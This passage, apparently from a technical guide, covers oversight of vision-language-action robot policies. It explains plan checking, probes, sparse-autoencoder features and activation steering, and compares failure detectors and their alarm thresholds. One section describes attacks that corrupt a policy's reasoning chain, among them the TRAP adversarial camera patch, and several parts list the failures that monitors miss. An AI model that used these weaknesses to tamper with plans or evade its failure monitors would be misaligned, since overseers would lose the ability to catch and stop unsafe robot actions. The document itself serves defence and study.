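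Subtask commands are easier to check. An overseer can read "Pick up one slice of tomato" in about a second and a half, but the movement is so short that the gripper may reach the tomato just as they finish reading. Longer steps, such as carrying a tray across a room, leave more time.

Software can compare the plan with the movement much faster than a person can. The method developed by Wu and colleagues works as follows:

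1. The policy writes a plan for the next step.
2. It generates several possible movements, ten in most of their tests.
3. A simulator predicts how each movement would end.
4. A vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the plan.
5. The robot carries out the first movement that passes.

The reported latency with ten candidates was 347 ms, the time in which the arm in the running example receives 17 commands. On familiar tasks, the method raised success by 8%, to between 94% and 97%. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, success fell to 45%, still more than 17 points above the next-best method.

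All of these tests ran in simulation, where the predictions could use an exact copy of the robot's world. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and either would introduce errors. The vision-language model can also misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object. The method checks the movement against the policy's own plan, so if the plan is to pick up the cleaning fluid, the check helps the robot do that more reliably.

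### Who can change the text?

An intruder can corrupt the reasoning chain through the same interface that lets an overseer correct it. In the DeepThinkVLA experiment, changing object names in the reasoning reduced success from 97.3% to 76.5%, even though the user's instruction was correct. An attacker seeking a particular outcome might do more damage than these mechanical changes did. The attacker would need access to the software between the step that generates the text and the step that computes the commands, but not physical access to the robot.

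Trinh and colleagues point out that common safeguards, such as filtering instructions or asking the user to confirm them, don't check the reasoning chain. A site should therefore restrict who can edit the chain, and log both the version the policy generated and the version it used. If the two differ and the log shows no authorised edit, the robot should stop.

This comparison won't catch every attack. Trinh and colleagues describe one called TRAP, in which a specially designed patch in the camera's view changes the reasoning the policy generates, so the two logged versions would be identical but both wrong.

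### A check that an operator can run

An operator can test whether the stated plan affects a particular robot's actions by editing the plan and comparing the actions that follow. If the software allows such edits, most of this test can run on recorded data without moving the arm. Customers who use the policy through an online service may need the provider's help to edit the plan.

1. Place two harmless objects, such as a sponge and a plastic cup, where the robot can reach either of them. Tell it to pick up the sponge, and record the images, joint state, reasoning chain and starting noise just before it reaches out. Do this for 20 different arrangements.
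2. For each recording, run the policy again with its own text put back unchanged. The predicted movement should stay almost the same. If it doesn't, the editing interface is disturbing the policy, and the remaining results will be hard to interpret.
3. Change "sponge" to "cup" throughout the reasoning chain, but leave the instruction alone. Use the same starting noise, so that chance doesn't alter the movement.
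4. Run the policy once more with the reasoning chain left empty.
5. Draw the predicted paths over the images, and ask someone who doesn't know which text was used to mark which object each one approaches.
6. Repeat a few of the cases on the real arm, at low speed and with nobody in reach, because one predicted chunk covers only the first second or so.

If the path turns towards the cup in 18 of the 20 edited cases, the text strongly influences which object this robot chooses. It is then worth letting the overseer correct the text, and the editing interface needs protection. If the path turns in only two cases, the overseer should watch the arm and not rely on the text. Even if it turns in all 20, the text could still have no effect in up to about 15% of similar cases, by the same 3/n rule that applies to failure rates. The result holds only for this type of choice and this version of the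 model, so the operator should keep the 20 recordings and run them again after every update.

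## Inspecting the policy's internal activations

Many VLA policies write no plan, and those that write one don't always follow it. But every VLA policy computes its commands from activations. If engineers could interpret these, an overseer might learn which object the arm is about to reach for, or why a predicted path went through a visible cup. This is difficult because a single prediction can produce about 29 million unlabelled numbers.

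Each layer of the network outputs a list of numbers for each token. A token can represent a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or part of the coming movement. According to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), no single number in the list has a meaning a person could name. This is because of superposition, which means that the network spreads each property over many numbers and uses each number for many properties. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers in a list.

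### Reading one property with a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

ξ̂ = wᵀx + b

Here x is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and ξ̂ the probe's estimate of a property such as the gripper's height. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fit their probes as follows:

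1. They run the policy on recorded inputs and save the output of one layer, averaged over all tokens.
2. They pair each saved list x⁽ⁱ⁾ with the true value ξ⁽ⁱ⁾ of the property.
3. They choose the w and b that minimise the squared error Σ(wᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ + b − ξ⁽ⁱ⁾)². For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the gripper is closed, they use a loss suited to probabilities.

Engineers should then test the probe on whole attempts that were left out of its training data. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so splitting them at random would make the probe look better than it is.

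Buurmeijer and colleagues probed OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on simulated LIBERO tasks and two datasets of real-robot recordings, DROID and BridgeData V2. The probes generally read the robot's state more accurately than its upcoming action, and probes of π0.5 gave the best average results on LIBERO and DROID. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which probes read properties such as object positions from most layers of OpenVLA with over 90% accuracy.

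A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, which is expected if the camera image contained it. The policy's commands may still not depend on that information, just as a car's speed doesn't depend on its speedometer needle.

### Finding features without labels

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of recurring patterns, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few of them. Swann and colleagues use this version:

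z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x̃))

x̂ = W_dec z = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

The encoder W_enc turns the rescaled activations x̃ into one number per feature. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative ones to zero. The decoder W_dec adds up the directions v of the active features to rebuild x̃, and a last step reverses the rescaling. Training minimises the difference between the original and rebuilt activations, with an extra term that brings unused features back into use. In one layer of π0.5, 2,048 activations become 2,048 features, of which at most 100 are active.

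To learn what one of the autoencoder's features represents, a person has to look at the moments when the feature is active and work out what they have in common. Swann and colleagues did this for 120 randomly chosen features from π0.5 and OpenVLA and could interpret 95 of them, or 79%.

An overseer may also look for a concept and find no feature for it. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of vision-language models that don't control robots, found that ordinary sparse autoencoders often lack features for the concepts users want. Most of the features were hard to interpret, ineffective for steering, or both.

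Autoencoders have an advantage over probes in that they can help compare different networks. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses them to compare VLA policies with world-action models, including the features active while a world-action model predicts future images.

### Changing a feature and watching the arm

Suppose a feature is active whenever the gripper is above a cup. The feature may help to control the grasp, or it may only reflect what the wrist camera shows at that moment. A recording of its activity looks the same in both cases. Steering can distinguish between them, because researchers change the feature and see whether the arm moves differently. They add a multiple of the feature's direction v to a layer's output y while the policy runs:

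y′ = y + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. A large enough change will disturb any network, so a different movement is good evidence only if it fits the feature's label and adding a random direction of the same length doesn't produce it.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered policies through directions linked to words. They studied the feed-forward part of each layer, where every unit adds a fixed list of numbers wᵢ in proportion to its activation fᵢ:

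FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Each wᵢ has the same form as the network's final output, which scores every token in the vocabulary, so the researchers could calculate which words each unit favours. Many units still favoured groups of related words, although robot training had taught the network to output only movements.

They then picked 10 or 20 units linked to "fast" or "slow" and fixed their activations at a chosen value. In simulation, OpenVLA attempted each of ten long LIBERO tasks ten times per setting. The "fast" units made the hand move 27.73% farther on average than the "slow" ones, and all ten matched comparisons were statistically significant. Both versions were steered, so this figure doesn't show how far either departed from the policy's normal movement. In another test, units linked to "up" had little effect in the early layers, but those in the late layers produced almost as much displacement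 as units in all layers.

Häon and colleagues also report steering a physical UR5 arm running π0-FAST. They first trained the policy on 75 demonstrations of moving a toy penguin at various heights and 120 of moving a toy seal at various speeds. The instructions didn't mention height or speed. They compared steering to running the unmodified policy, adding a word to the instruction, and steering randomly chosen units.

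Buurmeijer and colleagues use a probe to choose the smallest change that brings a property into a permitted range. If the probe's reading is above the limit ξ_max, they add

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) w / ‖w‖²

to the activations. The new reading is then exactly at the limit:

wᵀ(x + u) + b = ξ̂ + (ξ_max − ξ̂) = ξ_max.

If the probe reads a height of 30 cm and the limit is 20 cm, the method changes the reading to 20 cm. Later layers may not respond as intended, so tests of the robot's behaviour have to establish whether the hand stays below 20 cm. With π0.5 in LIBERO and on a physical robot, the method made the robot keep to the chosen limits more often without losing its ability to do the tasks.

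### One feature, from recording to movement

Swann and colleagues' work on a feature called F128 shows the whole process:

1. **Collecting activations.** They ran a version of π0.5 trained for LIBERO on 1,693 recorded episodes of 40 tasks, or 273,465 time steps. At each step they saved the output of layer 5 in the vision-language part, averaged over all tokens.
2. **Finding the feature.** They trained an autoencoder on these lists and plotted the activity of its features beside the camera images. F128 had short peaks at similar points in many tasks.
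3. **Labelling it.** They looked up the episodes in which F128 was most active. It became active when the gripper was above the target object, and rose as the object moved to the centre of the wrist camera's view. They labelled it "pre-grasp alignment".
4. **Changing it.** They added F128's direction to every token in the layer, from the tenth time step until the end of the attempt. The robot executed five commands from each chunk before the next prediction.
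5. **Watching the robot.** In three simulated tasks, involving a bowl, a moka pot and a can of soup, the arm approached the right object and then hovered above it without picking it up.

Hovering fits the label, but an arm might also hover because the change had disrupted the policy in some general way. A second feature from the same layer, F1902, makes that less likely. It was active while the arm carried an object and became stronger near the destination. When the researchers steered with it, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. In the soup task, the arm hit the basket and pushed it aside.

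Retraining the autoencoder from other random starting points produced features with similar patterns of activity, so the original features are probably not an accident of one training run. However, Swann and colleagues acknowledge that steering with many equally clearly labeled features had little or no predictable effect. F128 is one of the features for which steering worked better.

### Features that recur and features tied to a few demonstrations

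F128 is active in more than 99% of the LIBERO episodes. Most features are active in only a few similar scenes, often for long stretches, and Swann and colleagues call these "memorised". To sort thousands of features, they hand-labelled 30 and fitted this formula for the probability that a feature is general:

P = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

Here σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The term o is how often the feature switches on in an episode where it appears, c is the share of episodes where it appears, a is its average peak strength, and r is the average fraction of an episode that it stays on.

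By this measure, only 32 of 2,044 features in the layer that contains F128 were general. A version of π0.5 trained on DROID, which has far more varied tasks and scenes, had 104 out of 2,046. Across four layers, 97% of features were memorised for LIBERO and 89% for DROID.

The exact shares deserve little weight because the formula can misclassify features. Feature F1939, for example, marks the robot's starting position, appears in 73% of episodes and switches on once in each. The formula gives it a probability of only 0.27, so it counts as memorised even though it means the same thing in every scene. The difference between the datasets is more informative. It suggests that a policy trained on a narrow set of demonstrations warrants more testing in rearranged scenes.

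### Information that is present but has little effect

A policy can represent information without using it. The clearest evidence comes from *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), which studied five VLA policies in more than 420,000 attempts. Linear probes could easily read the instruction from the activations, but in four of the five policies, the image outweighed the instruction whenever the scene alone made the goal clear.

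They also gave policies an empty instruction. The table shows success with the correct instruction and then with none. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, and X-VLA is a smaller flow-matching policy.

| Policy | Goal suite | Object suite | Spatial suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 90% → 6% | 92% → 22% | 88% → 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.8% → 12% | 99.2% → 96% | 92.4% → 58% |
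| X-VLA | 98.8% → 10% | 98.8% → 60% | 95.6% → 48% |

Whether a policy uses a piece of information can depend on the scene. OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction in the Object suite, so correctly decoding "alphabet soup" with a probe during one of those attempts reveals little about why the arm reaches for the soup. The same policy depended heavily on the instruction in the Goal suite, where one scene allows ten different tasks.

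An empty instruction is unusual, and a policy might behave differently when given a wrong one. Wulff and Cangelosi's *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO's Long suite, using five kinds of altered instruction: synonyms, more general words, reversed directions, references to objects missing from the scene, and no text.

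To locate the effect, they used activation patching. They ran the policy on the altered instruction, replaced one layer's activations with those from the correct instruction, and measured how much this changed the error in the predicted movement:

effect of layer ℓ = M(altered run with the original activations in layer ℓ) − M(altered run)

M measures how far the prediction is from what the human demonstrator did. Both policies reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, but comparatively little to general wording or missing objects, so an overseer can't assume a robot will hesitate when asked for an object that isn't there.

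Wulff and Cangelosi found that swapping "left" and "right" in the instruction to GR00T N1.7 had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement but changed the overall pattern of activations comparatively little. A display that highlights the largest internal changes could therefore miss a change that sends the arm the wrong way. They worked with recordings, so their results concern only predicted movements, and they don't claim to show whether the policies interpret instructions correctly.

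### Why some features steer the arm and others don't

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report results that at first seem to contradict the F128 experiment. They looked for features linked to events such as a grasp or a release. Software marked points where the hand's path changed, grouped similar moments by image, robot state and time, and ranked features by whether their activity spiked or switched at those moments. This avoids labelling each feature manually, but it can miss an event that doesn't alter the hand's path, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

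They then scaled selected features up or down and added only the resulting difference to the activations:

h′ = h + (α − 1) Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here h is the original list, zᵢ is the current strength of a selected feature and dᵢ is its direction. Setting α to 0 removes the selected features but leaves anything the autoencoder fails to capture. In OpenVLA, changing individual event-linked features measurably reduced success. The vision-language part of π0.5, which contains F128, barely responded to changes in single features. The action expert in π0.5 failed under almost every selection of features based on the rankings.

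The two experiments tested different things. Swann and colleagues added F128's direction even when the feature was inactive, which shows that it can change the movement. Jin and colleagues scaled each feature's existing strength, so removing a feature tests whether the policy depends on it. Both results could be right if π0.5 stores the same information in several features.

The autoencoder may also lose something essential. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activations in one middle layer of OpenVLA with the autoencoder's reconstruction, success fell from 68% to zero, even though the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation. OpenVLA chooses each part of a command from 256 values, so a small error can select the wrong value, and the errors build up as the robot moves. π0.5 still succeeded in more than 95% of attempts after such replacements. But when Grant and colleagues averaged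 π0.5's activations over the 50 commands of a chunk before reconstructing them, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of whole layers while π0.5 performed one task, then inserted them while the robot faced another scene with another instruction. The arm followed the recorded task's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, compared with 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. In tests on a physical UR10e arm, they moved the target block 10–15 cm after recording the activations. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the block's old position, where it picked up a different block or closed its gripper on nothing.

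Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies replay movements tied to fixed positions. The insertion experiment seems weaker support for this than one might infer from the 99.6% figure, because they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. These layers lead almost directly to the commands, so the old movement would probably reappear however much the policy normally relies on visual input. Tests that move objects and leave the activations alone are better evidence about normal operation. Grant and colleagues cite one in which moving the objects slightly reduced the success rate of π0.5 to at most 38% and the rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero.

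However, there is also good evidence that the activations do contain directions that people can name and use to move an arm, though a name alone isn't enough to identify them. Grant and colleagues note that Swann's team used features to steer which object a physical robot chose when it had no instruction, and that Buurmeijer's team changed both the choice of object and the type of grasp.

### When the right object appears inside

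In the earlier example, the arm knocked over a cup in full view on its way to the sink. If an investigator fits a probe for the cup's position, runs it on the recorded image and finds the correct position to within a centimetre, the network probably detected the cup. The arm's path may still not have depended on the cup's position.

To test whether the policy uses the cup's position, the investigator can shift the activations until the probe's estimate of that position moves 10 cm to the left, keep the starting noise the same, and compare the predicted paths with and without the shift. If the path bends away from the new position, the policy uses the position, and the fault probably lies in how much distance it keeps from the cup. If a random change of the same size bends the path just as much, the result is only weak evidence that the policy uses the position.

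A path that stays the same is harder to interpret. The policy may ignore the cup, or it may take the cup's position from another layer or direction that the change didn't affect. The investigator can repeat the test at other layers, and can also edit the cup out of the image. If neither test changes the path, the cup probably had little influence on it.

A live display of the policy's internal activations adds almost nothing to the camera view if it shows "cup" while the arm is reaching for a cup. Showing "glass" instead would be more useful if earlier tests had shown that this signal affects which object the arm picks up, because the overseer could then stop the arm before it reaches the glass.

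### Which method suits which job

| Method | Before deployment or after a failure | During a task | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Checks whether a known property is present | Yes | One small multiplication per prediction |
| Sparse autoencoder | Finds unexpected or memorised features | Possible, for features that someone has already tested | About 0.2% more multiplications for one layer of π0.5 |
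| Steering with a probe | Tests whether a direction affects the movement | Possible, with separate safety limits | About 1% more inference time |
| Activation patching | Locates the layers where a changed input matters | No | One more run for every layer tested |

The autoencoder figure is a rough estimate. Encoding one token takes 2,048 × 2,048 multiplications, or about 4 million, compared with roughly 2 billion in the language model. Buurmeijer and colleagues measured the 1% figure for steering, which would add less than a millisecond to the 76 ms prediction in the running example. At that speed, patching all 18 layers of π0.5's action expert one at a time would take at most about 1.4 seconds per image set, which is fast enough to use after an accident but too slow while the arm is moving.

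Wulff and Cangelosi also tried attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates the effect of every layer from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. Its estimates closely matched the full test for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so an investigator should confirm them with the full test.

The larger burden is probably people's time, because someone has to label examples for a probe or study an autoencoder's features, and then run the robot to find out which of the resulting directions affect its movement. A new version of the model can change those directions, so someone has to recheck the work after every update. Probes that predict failure are the most natural candidates for live use, because they can be useful without explaining why the robot is about to fail.

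Customers who reach the policy only through an online service usually can't inspect its activations, but they can still test the robot's behavior. With the robot running at low speed and nobody in reach, they can leave the instruction empty, name an absent object or move the target 10 cm. If the robot does the same thing each time, that suggests the policy is ignoring the instruction and the target's position.

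Steering the policy's activations while the robot is running needs the most care because it changes the same network whose mistakes it is meant to correct. A clear feature label also doesn't guarantee the intended motion, since the arm that pushed the basket aside was following a clearly labeled feature. If a robot must stay below 0.5 m/s near people, a separate safety function that measures the arm's actual speed should enforce that limit.

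## Raising an alarm when the policy is failing

An overseer can't watch the robot every second, so it helps if software monitors the policy too. A failure detector computes a score after each prediction, and a higher score means the rollout looks more likely to fail. When the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, which stops the robot or calls a person.

The detector can raise a false alarm, interrupting a rollout that would have succeeded, or it can miss a failure. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed failures but increases false alarms. Even a correct alarm can come too late to prevent harm.

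### How SAFE turns activations into a score

Most earlier detectors had to be trained separately for each task, which is impractical for a policy that may receive any instruction. *SAFE* presents a single detector for many tasks, including tasks it was not trained on. The idea came from a plot of π0-FAST's activations in LIBERO-10. When rollouts of different tasks failed, their activations drifted into the same region of the plot. In one example, the activations stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot.

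The detector works as follows:

1. **Features.** At each prediction, it takes the activations of the last layer, just before the network turns them into tokens or movements. In π0, there is one list of numbers for every command in the chunk and every flow-matching step. The detector reduces them all to one or two lists, for example by taking the first or last, and joins these into a single list e.
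2. **Score.** A small network g turns e into one number, and σ squeezes this to between 0 and 1. The score is the running total: s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).
3. **Threshold.** If s(t) exceeds a threshold δ(t), the software raises an alarm.

To train g, the researchers ran the policy many times and labelled each rollout y = 1 for a failure or y = 0 for a success. Training minimises

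L = Σ [y Σ(t − s(t)) + (1 − y) Σ s(t)],

where the outer sum runs over rollouts and the inner ones over time. This pushes the score towards its maximum, t, in failed rollouts and towards zero in successful ones. Nobody has to mark when a failure began. A second version, SAFE-LSTM, replaces the running total with a small network that has a memory, so its score can fall again if the robot recovers. Either version trains in about a minute and adds less than 1 ms to a prediction.

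### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from the scores of past successes. In the simplest version, an engineer takes 99 successful rollouts, notes the highest score in each and sorts them. To limit false alarms to 10%, the engineer uses the 90th lowest as the threshold. If a new success resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold.

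SAFE uses a version that varies with time, because even a successful rollout's score changes as the task proceeds:

δ(t) = μ(t) + h(t)

Here μ(t) is the average score of the successful calibration rollouts at time t, and h(t) is a margin that is wider where those scores vary more. The method chooses the margin so that

P(s(t) ≤ δ(t) at every t, for a new success) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.1, at most 10% of successful rollouts should trigger an alarm at any point.

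This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. The calculation uses no failed rollouts, so even a detector that produced random scores would satisfy the guarantee, while catching only about 10% of failures.

The guarantee also holds only if new rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts. A new task, a shifted camera or an updated model can break this condition. When the researchers calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on unseen ones, false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

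### How well SAFE separates failures from successes

ROC-AUC, the standard measure of a detector's ranking ability, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. As a percentage, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On unseen tasks in simulation, SAFE averages 78.0, ranging from 73.3 for π0 on LIBERO-10 to 84.8 on the SimplerEnv benchmark. The best older method averages 73.9.

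Detecting failures was harder on a physical Franka arm. Over 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures each, the score was 86.8 on familiar tasks but only 64.2 on unseen ones. The researchers suspect that these failures were too varied to produce similar internal representations in the network.

LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, whereas failures run until the time limit. A detector could therefore identify every failure from elapsed time alone, which would make it look much better than it is. To prevent this, the researchers compared successes and failures of the same task after the same amount of time.

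The token probabilities that some policies produce were poor warnings of failure. Four methods of turning them into a score averaged 54 to 62 on unseen simulated tasks and 46 to 54 on the real arm.

### Disagreement between chunks and distance from training data

Collecting failures on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous, so some detectors don't need examples of them. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold.

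One signal is disagreement between overlapping chunks. In the running example, the 25 unexecuted commands of each chunk cover the same moments as the start of the next one. The detector averages the gap between the two sets of predicted hand positions and divides it by how far the hand is due to move, since a 1 cm disagreement matters more in a delicate movement. It then smooths the result, because a policy can change its plan once for a good reason:

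new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest disagreement

Smoothing delays the alarm. At two predictions a second, a sudden and lasting disagreement takes seven predictions, or 3.5 seconds, to have half its full effect on the score. Real-time chunking probably also weakens the signal, because it makes each new chunk continue the old one.

The other signal is distance from the training data. Before deployment, engineers pass the training data through the policy and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the last layer's activations f. During a rollout, the detector computes

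D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

which measures how unusual the new activations are, given how much each direction normally varies. It does this separately for each position in the chunk and keeps the largest value. It also uses the same starting noise every time, so that only the observation changes the result. For π0.5, preparing the statistics for one task took about an hour.

Computing both signals, disagreement and distance, lengthened a π0.5 prediction from 77 to 78 ms. Seligmann and colleagues tested them on six real tasks with about 80 rollouts each. Disagreement worked well when a failing robot made jerky movements, and distance worked better when the robot kept repeating the same attempt.

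Combining disagreement and distance wasn't always an improvement. With π0.5 on a long kitchen task, disagreement alone scored 0.99, distance alone 0.62 and the combination 0.74. These scores summarise the trade-off between true alarms and caught failures, and 1 is perfect.

Both signals can miss mistakes that the robot makes while moving smoothly, such as stopping with the job half done or ignoring the instruction. For example, a robot carrying cleaning fluid to the dinner table might trigger neither. Disagreement requires only the predicted chunks, so customers of an online service can compute it without access to the activations.

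### Where the policy's attention falls

*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calculates attention, meaning how strongly each image patch influences the predicted movement. It uses object masks to add up the shares of attention for four groups: the objects in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper. It then compares how these shares change over time with how they changed in a recording of a successful rollout. The comparison can stretch or compress time, so a slow robot doesn't count as a failing one. The software stops the robot if the difference stays above a threshold for three seconds, after a two-second settling period.

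In LIBERO-Goal tests with 130 reworded instructions for each of four policies, the method stopped 87–100% of failures, but also 3–5% of successes. It caught every failure by π0.5, but there were only 11, so its true miss rate for that policy could still be more than 20%.

Most of the undetected failures were physical slips, in which the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. The method also needs masks of the objects and a successful recording of the same or a similar task. The main tests used perfect masks from the simulator. With masks from an image-recognition model, detection fell by at most five percentage points, though the gripper's mask still came from the simulator. The method has not been tested on a physical robot.

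### Task progress

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fit a linear probe to estimate how much of the task remains. In a successful demonstration of length T, the correct answer at time t is 1 − t/T, so software can label the training data automatically. The alarm score is the difference between the probe's estimate and the share that should remain by then:

score = estimate − (1 − t/T̄),

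where T̄ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If demonstrations last 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. An estimate of 0.8 at that point gives a score of 0.3, which means that the robot is well behind.

The probe can be trained without examples of failure and takes only 0.026 ms per prediction. But its score includes elapsed time, so it can raise a false alarm when a robot is slow but about to succeed. Including elapsed time may also inflate the probe's results in tests where failures run until the time limit.

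Some failures barely change the estimate. When a real arm poured coffee beans, the probe scored 26 at telling failed moments from normal ones, where chance is 50. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that spilled beans cover little of the image and that a spill can happen even when the robot moves normally.

### A second model that watches the video

A vision-language model can judge the camera images without access to the policy. It could in principle detect that the robot has picked up the wrong bottle, which the policy's activations may not show.

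Its main drawback is that it is slow. In tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a model called Robometer took 550 ms per judgement, during which the arm in the running example receives 27 commands. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 2.3 seconds per judgement for another model, enough time for 117 commands. They also say that such models tend to recognise a failure only once it is fully visible.

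| Signal | Data needed | Added delay | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (SAFE) | Successes and failures | Less than 1 ms | Kinds of failure absent from its training |
| Disagreement between chunks | Successes, to set the threshold | Almost no computation, but seconds of smoothing | Smooth, confident mistakes |
| Distance from training data | The policy's training data, and successes | About 1 ms, together with chunk disagreement | Mistakes in familiar-looking scenes |
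| Attention (OGAM) | Successful recordings and object masks | Extra computation for each prediction, and at least 5 s before a stop | Slips while reaching for the right object |
| Task progress | Successful demonstrations | 0.03 ms | Small or sudden accidents, such as spills |
| Second model watching video | None, or successes and failures for further training | 0.55–2.3 s | Anything too fast or too small to see in time |

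### Teaching a detector when a failure begins

SAFE labels every moment of a failed rollout as a sign of failure, even if most of the rollout went well. For example, a robot may grasp a carrot correctly and then drop it beside the bowl. Training on these labels can lead the detector to treat a correct grasp as a warning sign.

Hide-and-Seek, the detector by Park and colleagues, also learns from labels for whole rollouts but uses them differently. It compares the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one, and training penalises it unless the first exceeds the second by a margin m:

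loss = max(0, m − highest score in the failure + highest score in the success)

The first term requires a high score at only one moment of the failed rollout. The second term treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure and encourages higher scores after that point than before it.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, label when each failure began and train their detector, VLA-TuG, on only the part of each failed rollout before that point. They argue that an early alarm depends on what comes before the failure, whereas later activations show what a failed rollout looks like. Gemini labelled the videos for about one cent per failed rollout, so the detector's timing depends on Gemini's judgement.

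VLA-TuG also classifies the likely failure into one of ten categories, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. On unseen tasks in simulation, its top prediction was correct up to 79% more often than always predicting the most common category. On a real robot with an unseen task, the improvement was only 8%, so it would be unwise to let this prediction decide how a robot responds to an unfamiliar failure.

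### Comparing detectors on the same tasks

Results from different papers are rarely comparable, because a policy that fails wildly is easier to monitor than one that fails subtly. The table therefore includes only comparisons in which the same researchers tested both detectors on the same policy and tasks. All results are for unseen tasks, and each row uses the better of SAFE's two versions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of failures detected and the percentage of successes not flagged, so random guessing would average 50.

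| Policy and tasks | Measure | SAFE | Newer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | Balanced accuracy | 77.5 | Hide-and-Seek: 83.4 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | Balanced accuracy | 80.1 | Hide-and-Seek: 89.2 |
| π0.5, real arm, cube tasks | Balanced accuracy | 79.7 | Hide-and-Seek: 91.4 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen tasks | Balanced accuracy | 87.8 | Hide-and-Seek: 97.2 |
| π0.5, VLABench simulation | Ranking (ROC-AUC) | 89.6 | Progress Probe: 90.0 |
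| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | Early detection | 39.9 | VLA-TuG: 47.9 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-10 | Early detection | 51.2 | VLA-TuG: 47.4 |
| Real robot, one unseen task at a time | Early detection | 25.1 | VLA-TuG: 25.8 |

The "early detection" score counts only alarms raised at or before the labelled start of the failure and is averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms at the start of a rollout would score 20, so neither detector did much better than chance on the real robot.

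Hide-and-Seek has the most consistent advantage over SAFE. The Progress Probe roughly matches SAFE without needing any failures for training, which may matter more to a small site than a few points of accuracy. Darwish and colleagues compared their attention signal with a probe like SAFE's, using the same rule for stopping the robot. The attention signal stopped more failures than the probe for three of the four policies, but for OpenVLA-OFT it stopped 87% and the probe stopped 100%.

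The developers of the newer detectors ran all these comparisons and had an interest in the outcome. An independent test of all the detectors on one set of real rollouts would be more convincing.

### Limiting missed failures as well as false alarms

Podolinsky and colleagues also address the gap in SAFE's guarantee. Their calibration uses failed rollouts as well as successful ones and looks for a threshold h that meets two limits:

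P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

An engineer might ask for at most 10% false alarms and at least 80% early detection, with 90% confidence that both limits hold. The method tests a range of thresholds against the calibration data and accepts only those that meet both limits with that confidence. If none qualifies, it reports that the detector can't meet the request.

In 14 simulated runs with different training and test sets, it found no threshold in four to seven, depending on the limits. An engineer who gets this result knows before deployment that either the detector is too weak or there is too little calibration data.

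When the method found a threshold, both limits held in every run on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of such runs and the early-detection limit in 57–90%, while ordinary conformal thresholds met their false-alarm limit in at most 21% of runs. This comparison somewhat favours the new method because it excludes runs where that method found no threshold. Neither approach offers a guarantee for tasks that differ from those in the calibration set.

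### How many alarms are true

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails 100 of 1,000 attempts. A detector that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successes raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so only 47% of its alarms are true. It also misses 20 failures.

The general formula is

share of true alarms = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f),

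where π is the share of rollouts that fail, c the share of failures caught and f the share of successes flagged. The same detector gives very different results as π changes:

| Failures in 1,000 rollouts | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 400 | 320 | 60 | 84% |

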